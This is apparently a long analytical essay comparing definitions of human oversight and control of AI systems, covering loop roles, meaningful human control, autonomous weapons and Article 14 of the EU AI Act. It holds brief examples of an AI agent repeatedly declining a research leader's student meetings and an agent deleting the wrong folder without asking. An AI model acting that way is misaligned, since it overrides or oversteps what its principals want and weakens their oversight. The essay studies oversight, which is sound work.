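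This makes "oversight implies the corrective role" a poor summary of the law, but it does not refute Baum and Laux's taxonomy, because they say they are not trying to explain the Act's terms. Their criticism of Article 22 depends only on the weaker claim that a compulsory signature is not, by itself, oversight.

They do allow one person to hold both roles. The driver of an autonomous car may have to choose the destination, which makes her a gate, and may also be able to take over the driving, which makes her a switch. Roles can overlap in medicine too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human-AI work into a task layer, where people and the AI do the work, and an oversight layer, where people watch the work and correct it. A radiologist who uses the AI's flags to reach a diagnosis belongs to the task layer. But their example of real-time oversight is also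 a radiologist, who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient, and in a small hospital one doctor could do both jobs.

The double role is a problem because she is checking a process she belongs to. Baum and Laux suggest that the hospital could have someone independent, such as a senior colleague, review patterns across many cases, or could design the software to show her when her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

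A human who stands outside the decision process isn't necessarily independent of the system either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and is on the loop because she can override its alerts. After long use, though, she has learned to recognise danger in patients the way the system does, and she may miss what it misses. They call human and machine "hybrid" when the person could not have formed the same judgement without the system, and "complementary" when she could. Either can occur whether the human must approve each decision or can only intervene to stop it, so a hospital cannot tell from the overseer's causal role alone whether her judgement is independent.

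### Control before, oversight after

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight differently, starting from research on company boards. In that research, control is the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight is watching what others do without doing it directly. Applied to AI, control covers the technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and it need not involve a person. For example, a car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build fixed limits into it.

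Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" to mean either a review of what a system has done or work at the level of management and governance. It includes appeals, accident reports and legal liability. It detects failures, corrects them where possible, and gives firms a reason to avoid future ones.

A real-time veto fits awkwardly into this division. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system as it runs and triggers control when something goes wrong. The reviewer therefore exercises oversight while she watches the day's refusals and control when she stops one. The two schemes classify four arrangements the bank might choose as follows.

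| Arrangement at the bank | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal goes out until the reviewer approves it | In the loop; not oversight by itself | Control |
| Refusals go out at five unless she objects | On the loop, synchronous; oversight if she is prepared and able to intervene | Watching is active oversight; stopping a refusal is control |
| A manager studies last month's refusals and has the system adjusted | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight |
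| The bank sets limits on the system in advance and revises them later | On the loop, anticipatory | Setting the limits is control; the decision to revise them may come from oversight |

The method of elimination can show whether the disagreement in the second row is only about words. Without using "oversight", "control", "supervision" or either "loop" term, the two pairs can still agree that the letters go out at five unless the reviewer acts, and that she can prevent a wrongful refusal only if she understands the file and has time to stop it. It is hard to find a sentence about the veto that one pair would accept and the other reject, so their disagreement over it appears to be wholly verbal.

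*Metis AI* (2026) adds to the confusion over terms. It calls human-in-the-loop review "supervisory" and reserves "constitutive", Baum and Laux's word for a gate, for people who do the work themselves with the AI's support. But it warns, much as Baum and Laux do, that people asked to review a finished recommendation tend to accept it.

The choice between "oversight" and "control" can matter once the word is in a rule, but it matters little under Article 14, because the article lists what the overseer must be able to do, including stopping the system. Even if Manheim and Homewood said that the article requires control as well as oversight, the provider would have to build the same stop button.

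The choice of definition matters more in texts that require "human oversight" without defining it. Suppose a firm has an appeals process and reports its accidents, but nobody there can intervene while the system is running. The firm has oversight as Manheim and Homewood define it, but no human overseer under the other definition. Neither pair would think this arrangement adequate where the harm is irreversible. A regulator who wants someone to be able to stop a refusal before it reaches the applicant should therefore state that requirement explicitly, because the word "oversight" alone won't ensure it.

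The two schemes would also lead a regulator to ask for different paperwork. Manheim and Homewood offer a form on which a firm records, for each method it uses:

- whether the method works before, during or after operation;
- which risks it addresses and what the humans do;
- what has to be true for it to work, and how it can fail;
- when the firm will review it.

A firm that answered the third item honestly would reveal a veto that works too slowly to prevent the harm. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, the firm would instead say who is a gate, who is a switch, and whether they are the same person. The two sets of answers would not conflict, so a regulator could ask for both.

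### Where the process begins and ends

The main objection to defining the terms by the human's causal role is that this role depends on what counts as "the process". Both papers largely concede this.

Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where machines make products and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. If the process is defined as only what the machines do, it is fully automated and the inspector oversees it from outside. If it is defined to include the inspection, it is a single system with a human in the loop. The inspector does the same work either way. Manheim and Homewood say that management decides which description to use, and that this choice can affect how the firm runs the system.

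The autonomous car that Baum and Laux describe runs several processes, and the driver's role differs between them. The car asks her to confirm each lane change, so she is a gate. It changes route to avoid traffic unless she objects, so there she is a switch. It brakes in an emergency too quickly for her to intervene, although she might be able to adjust the sensitivity beforehand, which would be anticipatory correction. Whether she is in the loop therefore depends on the process, and a manufacturer could choose to treat the whole journey as the process. Since the car cannot choose its own destination, the driver is a gate for the journey, and the manufacturer could advertise a "human in the loop" even if the car then drives itself for an hour.

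This is even easier with AI agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one step. The developer can still correctly say that the user was in the loop for the plan, even if the agent later deletes the wrong folder without asking.

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that regulations that exempt systems in which a human plays a role give firms an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without being more specific. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, classifies the legal requirements by the human's job instead of their causal role. The law may require a human to be the final decision-maker, the operator of a system or an input to its supply chain. He argues that organisations use each form to balance compliance with efficiency and to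 arrange who is liable.

The argument about signatures also depends on where the boundary of the process is drawn. If the process is the bank's whole procedure for deciding on loans, the reviewer who must sign every refusal is a gate. If it is only the software that produces recommendations, she is a switch, because the recommendations appear without her and she can override them. Article 14 seems to support the narrower boundary, since the output to be overridden is the AI system's, and the text on the European Commission's page mentions systems that provide recommendations for decisions people take. So she could still count as an overseer under the causal definition if the process is taken to be the software alone.

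One reply is that the definitions are relative but not arbitrary. Baum and Laux always define a role "with respect to a decision process", so the claim "there is a human in the loop" is incomplete until the firm says which process it means. Whether the human is a gate in that process is then a matter of fact, and a regulator can reject any claim that omits the process.

That makes the firm's choice visible but still leaves the choice to the firm. A regulator could go further and rule that a process ends when an outcome takes effect on somebody. The definitions already partly support this rule, since a process has to produce its decision "effectively", and a review counts as synchronous if it comes before the decision takes effect. The bank's process would then end when the applicant is refused, and the factory's when the product leaves the building. The car maker would have to answer for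 each lane change, rather than only for the journey as a whole.

Courts can also decide which step counts as the decision, and it is not always the last one. Baum and Laux mention the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The score is produced before the lender decides on the loan, so having a person at the lender sign off does not necessarily put a human in the process that matters legally.

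Manheim and Homewood let management choose the classification, but whichever label the firm picks, they want it to explain what its supervision is for and how it achieves that. They say the explanation should be public or open to outside review, because otherwise nobody can tell it from safety-washing. This remedy is weaker than a fixed boundary because the firm still writes the account, but it works even when a regulator does not yet know where the boundary should go.

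The research leader's agent is a case of that kind. Each time it declined a meeting, the refusal affected one student and was reasonable by itself, so defining the process as a single decision would leave out the harm. The process has to include at least a week of refusals, and somebody has to know beforehand that supervising students matters more to the research leader than keeping her diary tidy.

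## Defining control by whose reasons the system follows

The research leader's agent did nothing she had forbidden, and she could revise its instructions. It went wrong because it didn't account for something that mattered to her. Some philosophers therefore define control by whether a system's behaviour fits the reasons of the people behind it, whatever their place in the decision process.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the best-known definition of this kind in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats were already using "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons but had no detailed theory of what it required, so engineers did not know what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

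They don't think having a person at the controls is enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to every attack but has no real control over any of them. A soldier with plenty of time to decide may also lack control if she doesn't understand what the weapon can do.

### Tracking and tracing

The definition comes from the debate on free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is morally responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. The process leading to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances she would act differently if she had a strong reason to. The process must also be her own. A woman with agoraphobia who knows she ought to go out and help someone in the street, but can't leave the house, fails the first condition because her decision process doesn't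 respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may meet the first condition but fails the second, because somebody else put the process there.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about what happens inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines that people act through, such as a drone that a commander launches. They call their versions of the two requirements tracking and tracing.

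Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Its behaviour must change when the reasons or the facts change, though it doesn't have to understand morality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would report them when, and only when, they are there. It must also act on that information, for example by calling off an attack that the commander no longer has reason to make.

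A system that gives right answers can still fail if it reaches them for the wrong reasons. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs correctly. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier relied on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a loan system might correctly refuse applicants for years, but only because they lived in certain postcodes.

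The tracing condition requires that at least one person among those who design or use the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. The idea is familiar from drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink, knowing that she would drive.

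A weapon can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The weapon still meets the tracking condition if it responds to everything that matters on the missions it flies.

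Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. Suppose a bank's loan system cannot read handwritten payslips and refuses everyone who sends one. The manager knows that she answers for its decisions and has a report on her desk that explains the fault, but she hasn't read it. Tracing holds because she is in a position to understand the system, but tracking fails because it refuses people she would want to accept.

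If the manager reads the report and keeps using the system because it saves money, she may then have meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that both conditions are met, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same reasoning, a manager who knowingly accepts wrongful refusals has meaningful control over them. They accept this consequence because they think control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. Their definition is therefore better for identifying someone to hold responsible than for preventing harm.

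### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. The reasons may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would decide case by case. They suggest that a self-driving car should always obey traffic law, sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, and perhaps not follow one driver's peculiar interpretation of those conventions. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its driver is late and wants to speed may be under the meaningful control of people other than the driver.

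The bank's shareholders have a reason to avoid small loans that earn little, and applicants have a reason to want accurate decisions on their own cases. A system could follow either set of reasons, so the compliance officer and the lawyer could agree to define control by tracking and still disagree about whether the bank has it. They would at least have a substantive disagreement, about whose interests a lender should serve.

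The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't settle that question, because each of its words can be taken in several ways:

- "Meaningful" may describe the control, as it does in this account. It may also describe the human, so that a person without medical training could not have such control over software that reads X-rays. Or it may refer to what people control, on the view that humans should decide what is valuable in life.
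- "Human" may refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the decision. It may even describe a style of control, so that a machine that decides as a person would is under "human" control with nobody involved. The tracking condition alone comes close to this last meaning, and the tracing condition brings people back in.
- "Control" may be over the data that trains a system, the information it receives, its outputs or the situations in which anyone may use it.

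A bank's reviewer may control the outputs while nobody at the bank controls the training data. A regulator who requires "meaningful human control" therefore has to specify who must control what.

### Redesigning the concept

The 2018 paper presents tracking and tracing as a theory of meaningful human control. *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) calls this work conceptual engineering and argues that philosophers of technology often do it without recognising it. The paper begins with operational control, the concept engineers normally use, which a person has as long as she can physically intervene in a system.

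Applying operational control to cars leads to conclusions that they find hard to accept. A person in the driver's seat using adaptive cruise control has control merely because she could intervene, so she is potentially responsible for a crash. In a fully autonomous car, nobody has control, so nobody can be responsible, and some people take this as grounds for banning such cars. Veluwenkamp's work on self-driving cars also rejects causal influence as a basis for design.

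The proposed replacement is tracking with tracing, which makes the ability to intervene neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A driver who can grab the wheel but doesn't know when she should cannot make the car respond to her reasons, so being able to intervene isn't enough. Nor is it required, because a car might respond to the right reasons without her help. Ordinary usage gives the proposal some support. Veluwenkamp and colleagues note that people talk about "controlled explosions" in mining, although nobody can intervene once the explosion has started.

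Redefining responsibility could also close the responsibility gap. The gap depends on two assumptions, that responsibility requires control and that control requires the ability to intervene. The argument for a gap fails if we reject either one. So the dispute over whether autonomous machines create responsibility gaps is partly about definitions, and which definition we should choose depends on why we want to hold people responsible. If the aim is to compensate victims, the law can make a manufacturer pay under strict liability, which requires only a fairly simple causal connection. But criminal punishment usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and it would be unfair for a court to ignore these just to have someone to punish.

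### Three definitions applied to one weapon

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven use charts called value hierarchies to show how the choice of definition affects engineering. Each chart has a value at the top, a norm that serves it in the middle, and the design requirements that follow from the norm at the bottom. For an autonomous weapon, the value is that someone can be held responsible if things go badly, and the norm is that someone must have control. The design requirements depend on what "control" means.

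Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that responsibility requires direct control over what a weapon does. In the hierarchy based on his argument, control is operational, and a person has it if she can causally influence the outcome or could have done so earlier. A weapon that selects its own targets leaves no room for direct intervention, so it cannot meet Sparrow's requirement. The control must be direct for his argument to work, because causal influence alone would not rule out a drone that a commander could have kept on the ground.

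Johannes Himmelreich proposed "robust tracking control" as an alternative in 2019. On this definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give for which two things are true:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Engineers have to show that the weapon reliably does what the commander orders, but nobody needs to be able to intervene while it is in the air.

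Robust tracking control differs from the tracking condition, despite the similar names. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a tank at a crossroads, and a school bus then stops beside the tank. If the drone would destroy the tank whether or not the bus is there, she has robust tracking control over the tank's destruction. But the bus gives her a decisive reason not to attack, and a drone that cannot respond to that reason fails the tracking condition.

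Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven draw hierarchies for Sparrow's and Himmelreich's definitions. The last row of this table adds tracking with tracing to the comparison.

| Definition of control | What the drone's makers and users must provide | Could a drone that nobody can recall qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control, in Sparrow's direct form | A way for an operator to intervene directly | No |
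| Robust tracking control | Proof that the drone carries out orders reliably across similar situations | Yes |
| Tracking with tracing | Sensors and software that respond to facts such as the bus, and at least one person who understands the drone and her responsibility for it | Yes in principle, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in 2018 that weapons of the time could manage it on an open battlefield |

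A government that orders a drone "under human control" could therefore receive any of three different machines. Himmelreich's definition also leaves it unclear whether a commander controls accidents. If the drone kills a passer-by, she had control over the death if only situations with a passer-by count as relevantly similar, but not if situations in which nobody walks past also count, because then the death doesn't track her order. The definition needs an account of similarity to settle such cases.

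### Setting control in advance

Wood (2026) objects to the tracking condition because people control many devices that don't respond to moral reasons. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns how warm he feels and keeps his office at what feels to him like 72°F (22°C). One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, but he is expecting a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, so it doesn't track this moral reason. Wood says that he still controls the thermostat and that the mistake is his.

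This disagreement is largely verbal. Both sides can accept that the room got too cold, that Wood could have prevented it and that he is to blame. Wood requires less than the other side does for something to count as control. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. In that sense, we learn little about a weapon's safety from knowing that it is under meaningful human control, so other rules, such as the law against indiscriminate attacks, have to protect bystanders.

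Wood's own proposal is more useful on safety. It concerns "off the loop" systems, which nobody can guide or override after launch. He argues that people can control such systems beforehand by limiting how, where and when they are used. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines. She can require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, and program it never to attack anything bearing certain markings. Its range and ammunition also limit the damage it can do. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control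 requires people only in the policy loop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept part of this. They say that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists out, and they agree that control doesn't require anyone to be nearby when the system acts. But they doubt that following existing military procedures is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether her staff could switch it off, and whether the enemy could take it over. Procedures can't ensure that she is able to assess all this, even if they require her to.

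Wood also makes competence a condition of control, and he assumes that commanders act in good faith and that their weapons do not keep learning in the field. Under these conditions, he argues convincingly that people can establish control in advance. Such control closely resembles the anticipatory correction that Baum and Laux describe, except that nobody has to be able to revise the weapon's limits once it is on its way.

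Wood calls definitions that require human control over each attack "bans in disguise", and he attributes them to the campaign groups Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so nobody could use one freely and meet such a definition. These definitions would also prohibit anti-missile defences that often work with no person in or on the loop, and Wood considers those defences unobjectionable.

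The criticism is partly fair, because a state might endorse "meaningful human control" without realising that, under one definition, it had endorsed a ban. But Human Rights Watch says openly that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants. A definition also isn't wrong just because it would prohibit a weapon. Whether such weapons should be legal is a separate question, and both sides would do better to argue about it directly.

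Wood adds that a person can lose control even while she makes every decision. A commander who sets the limits of an autonomous weapon is using what he calls a "will-extending" system, because the machine carries out what she has already decided. An analyst who approves the targets that software recommends because she trusts it more than herself has "offloaded" her will, even though no strike takes place without her approval. Wood doesn't think all decision-support software has this effect, since design and training make a difference. The bank's reviewer with 1,000 files a day seems to be in the analyst's position. A manager who decides in advance which applicants the system may refuse could have more control over the refusals than the reviewer who clicks on each one.

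### Following reasons without a stop button

Tracking and tracing together do not require that anyone be able to stop the system, and Wood's definition allows weapons that nobody can stop. This is a serious problem if one purpose of human oversight is to ensure that people can correct or halt a system.

A defender of the tracking condition could reply that it already deals with the problem, because a system that responds to the relevant people's reasons would stop whenever they had good enough reason to want it to. A system that carried on regardless would not be under meaningful human control. That reading of the definition is correct, but people most need a way to stop a system when they have misjudged it. Suppose a bank believes that its loan system responds to applicants' finances and then discovers that it has been responding to their postcodes. The definition implies that the bank never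 had control, but the bank still needs a way to stop the refusals immediately.

Whether a system is under meaningful human control also depends on whose reasons count. A car could respond perfectly to its manufacturer's reasons and still keep driving when a passenger shouts at it to pull over.

A regulator can avoid the difficulty by also requiring a stop function, as Article 14 of the AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) similarly includes redundancy, or built-in safeguards, among his principles for safety-critical systems, and notes that the theory of meaningful human control did not include it. A remote supervisor who can take over when the user and the machine fail is one form of redundancy.

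### Testing the conditions

Calvert wants to turn the philosophical account into something that engineers in any field can use. From research on weapons, automated driving, healthcare and related ideas about control, he derives nine principles. Tracking, tracing and redundancy are three of them. The other six ask designers to:

- distinguish people close to a system's operation from more distant ones, such as regulators;
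- consider the whole system, including its surroundings;
- apply the concept both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
- keep improving the machine and the people who work with it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how the human and the machine share the work.

Calvert then arranges everyone who can influence a system by their distance from it. At a bank, the reviewer and the software would be at the centre, the software's developers and the people who train the reviewer further out, and regulators and the public furthest away. Tracing the connections between them shows who could change what the system does, and how.

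This is most useful for tracing. An auditor can ask who understands the system, what that person could do about a problem and whether they know they are responsible. Calvert and colleagues had already proposed a way to score the tracing condition for automated vehicles. He admits that tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define the relevant human reasons and check them separately for each system.

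Ordinary photographs could not expose the wolf classifier's fault, because in most of them the snow and the wolves appeared together. To test tracking, an auditor has to find or create cases in which the usual clues are misleading, such as a husky in the snow. For a loan system, she could take real applications, change only the postcode and see whether the decisions change. This test is easy to run and informative, but it works only for clues she has thought of.

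In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) tried to make the tracking condition specific enough to apply to cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They placed reasons on a scale from distant ones, such as society's norms, to the driver's immediate reasons. Suryana's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), argues that a car that responds to human reasons needs ways to identify the relevant people and quantify the reasons behind their actions.

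Suryana also calls meaningful human control "not an end-state but a principle" that should guide design. If so, the tracking condition may work better as guidance for engineers than as a legal duty, because a court must eventually decide whether a provider has complied with a legal duty.

Suryana also proposes that people who operate automated cars will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially dangerous. This creates a difficulty for tracing, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system may fall outside meaningful human control if the people in charge of it don't feel that its actions are theirs. A manufacturer that relied on the driver to meet the tracing condition would therefore have to keep her worried, even in a very safe car. It would probably do better to make one of its own engineers the responsible person.

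## Defining oversight by what the overseer can be shown to do

An engineer can accept responsibility for a self-driving car and still be unable to prevent a crash. Some researchers therefore judge oversight by whether the overseer can reduce the risk of harm. On the strictest version of this view, an arrangement isn't oversight if nobody in it can reduce that risk, however much training the overseer has had.

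The case for this view starts with the word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act. In the text on the European Commission's page, the article also directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. If the overseer can't reduce these remaining risks, appointing her leaves the public as exposed to them as before.

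Appointing her may even make things worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the work of Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. Fink adds that a human in the loop should not become an excuse to cut back other safeguards. A bank that trusts its reviewer to catch errors has less reason to fix its software. Fink also thinks that organisations set people up for failure by making them formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence.

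Under Article 14, it makes little difference whether we call useless oversight "ineffective" or say that it isn't oversight, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The choice matters more for the OECD's AI principles, which mention oversight without that requirement, or for a bank that promises its customers human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the milder position. They define only when oversight is effective, and they admit that their account is less helpful for deciding whether something is oversight at all. The strict view treats their conditions for effective oversight as conditions for any oversight.

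### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues treat risk reduction as the main objective of oversight and work out what a person needs to achieve it.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. Someone watching a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that rates university applicants may only need to be able to overwrite a rating and report the problem. If a bank's reviewer spots every wrongful refusal and objects each time, but her objections go to a mailbox nobody reads, she reduces no risk, however knowledgeable, alert and well-meaning she is.

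She also needs what philosophers call epistemic access, which here means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Even a reviewer whose overrides always take effect will miss wrongful refusals if her screen shows only a score and nobody has told her that the software can't read handwritten payslips.

The third condition is self-control, which means the overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. This overseer may also lack knowledge, because someone who isn't paying attention misses what is happening. Only self-control is missing if she sees a car heading for a barrier, knows which button stops it and wants to press it, but freezes.

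Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and other people. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have the other three qualities in full but lacks this one. More ordinary motives can interfere too. Overseers who have to file a report after every override may let an error stand because they doubt they could explain the change.

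The first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The racist is responsible but lacks fitting intentions, and so is ineffective. The reviewer with 1,000 files a day probably lacks the time to learn what she needs to know, so she is neither effective nor fully to blame. The definition of self-control comes from the same work by Fischer and Ravizza that inspired tracking and tracing.

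Most of this has a counterpart in Article 14. The override and the stop button give the overseer causal power, and the provisions on understanding the system and interpreting its output give her knowledge. But Sterz and colleagues find little in the article about intentions, and nothing about understanding the system's input. Fink sorts the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, her comprehension and her environment, with no separate heading for motives either. A provider could enable everything Article 14 lists for an overseer whose employer pays her by the file, giving her a strong incentive to click "approve".

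Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in their conditions, because a loan reviewer and a robot supervisor need different things and because effectiveness comes in degrees. Yet they criticize Article 14 as too vague for courts to apply uniformly, and they concede that their own account has the same fault. This vagueness also limits what the conditions can be used to prove. Knowledge is sufficient if it allows the overseer to achieve her objective, so the surest way to find out whether a reviewer knows enough is to see whether she catches wrong decisions. The four conditions are useful for explaining why oversight failed, but a test is needed to show that it works.

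### From the overseer to the outcome

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed what oversight is. The working group on definitions kept the four conditions but held that oversight is effective only when it reduces risks sufficiently. It also decided that oversight depends on training, design and organisational conditions but doesn't include them, which means a deployer can't count a training course as oversight.

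The framework by Gaube and colleagues grew out of the seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so a customer who happens to notice an error is not an overseer, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

- handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits;
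- error detection, in which she spots bad outputs and overrides them;
- synergy, in which she corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, ideally so well that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

The reviewer at the second bank caught only 15% of the wrong recommendations and introduced more errors than she corrected. Her work is poor by the standard of error detection and fails the standard of synergy. But the severity of the errors also matters, and she still reduced harm if the six errors she corrected would have made families lose their homes and the ten she introduced only delayed small loans by a day.

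Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns and have the system retrained or redesigned, and in the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. If a bank's reviewer misses most errors, a manager might still notice that many wrongful refusals involve handwritten payslips and get the provider to fix the software. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that splitting the work between two designated overseers created a risk that each would leave it to the other.

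The seminar left several questions open. Its legal group asked whether the AI Act permits highly autonomous systems in high-risk fields at all. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to bring a system to a "safe state", but the group on hiring found it difficult to say what that would be for a system that doesn't act in real time. Stopping a bank's loan software, for example, prevents wrongful refusals but also delays decisions for all applicants.

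### Checklists and experiments

In their paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues expect tests to fall between a checklist and an empirical study. A checklist can show that the deployer took certain steps, but not that a warning about automation bias changed how anyone works. It also has no natural end, since an auditor could always add another item, such as a maximum shift length or a particular skill.

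An empirical test can establish how well particular people oversaw a particular system. It can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups of reviewers different kinds of explanation and counting the errors each group catches. But running such a test requires expertise in studies with human participants, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test.

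Testing a reviewer reliably can take days of her time. Suppose the standard is to catch nine in ten planted errors, and a tester plants 20, all equally hard to spot. A reviewer who catches only eight in ten in the long run still has about a one in five chance of finding 18 or more and passing. If the tester plants 100, her chance of passing falls below one in a hundred. But if errors are to be as rare as in her normal work, where 40 files in 1,000 are wrong, the tester needs 2,500 files, which take the reviewer two and a half days.

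Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a reviewer who catches almost no errors can still clearly pass a checklist. Regulators would do better to choose whom to test based on the stakes, or at random.

### Safe enough

Testers also need to know which decisions were wrong, which they know for the errors they plant but often not for real files. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that automation bias will be hard to prove, partly because for many decisions nobody can identify the correct outcome an unbiased overseer would have reached. For example, an applicant refused a bank loan never gets the chance to repay it, so the bank won't find out by waiting whether the refusal was a mistake. Fairness is even harder to judge because, as Langer and colleagues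 point out, it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

Even if testers could identify every error, somebody would have to decide how many are acceptable. Baum and Laux, whose definition requires an overseer to reduce risks "substantially", say that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". The legal group at the Dagstuhl seminar also concluded, according to Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement. Missing one error in ten might be tolerable for small loans but not for doses of radiation. More experiments would help by showing what each threshold prevents and what its drawbacks are, but somebody would still have to choose one. Until technical standards or courts settle on a figure, testers will be able to score an overseer but not to determine whether the score is a pass.

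### Finding out too late

A definition based on results seems to reveal failure only after the damage is done. The bank would learn that it never had oversight only when people it had wrongly refused began to complain.

Defenders can answer that Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee a system effectively, and that planted errors or a simulated emergency can test this ability before it is needed. If the software makes no mistakes for a year, the overseer has nothing to prevent, but a drill can still show that she would have caught a mistake.

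The answer is weaker for rare and unfamiliar failures, because testers can plant only the errors they can think of. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say that organisations can achieve effective oversight only iteratively, so some learning will happen while the system is affecting real people. A regulator can ask for good test results before launch and records afterwards, but neither will prove that the overseer could handle a failure nobody anticipated.

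### When nobody does the job well

Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may be impossible in some settings, and they list what to do in those settings as an open question. If the law requires oversight and counts only successful oversight, a deployer in such a setting cannot lawfully use the system.

Someone who holds the strict view can say that this is the purpose of the requirement, since a system too dangerous to run without oversight should not be run if nobody can oversee it. Most deployers can also try other things first. A bank can give the reviewer fewer files. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that sets aside obviously sound outputs and leaves the overseer with the doubtful ones, and they discuss showing her the system's output only after she has formed her own view. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain groups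 of patients.

This reply overlooks cases where the system is better than the alternative. Suppose the software gets four loan decisions in 100 wrong, and the bank's staff get ten in 100 wrong without it. Banning the software because no reviewer can improve on it would more than double the number of wrong decisions. Article 14 leaves some room to allow such software, since oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks" and the overseer's abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate". Even so, it would be more honest for legislators to permit such uses openly, based on the software's record and its other safeguards, than for a bank to call an ineffective reviewer an overseer. Legislators could still require a manager who can switch the software off, and a test of whether she would do so in time.

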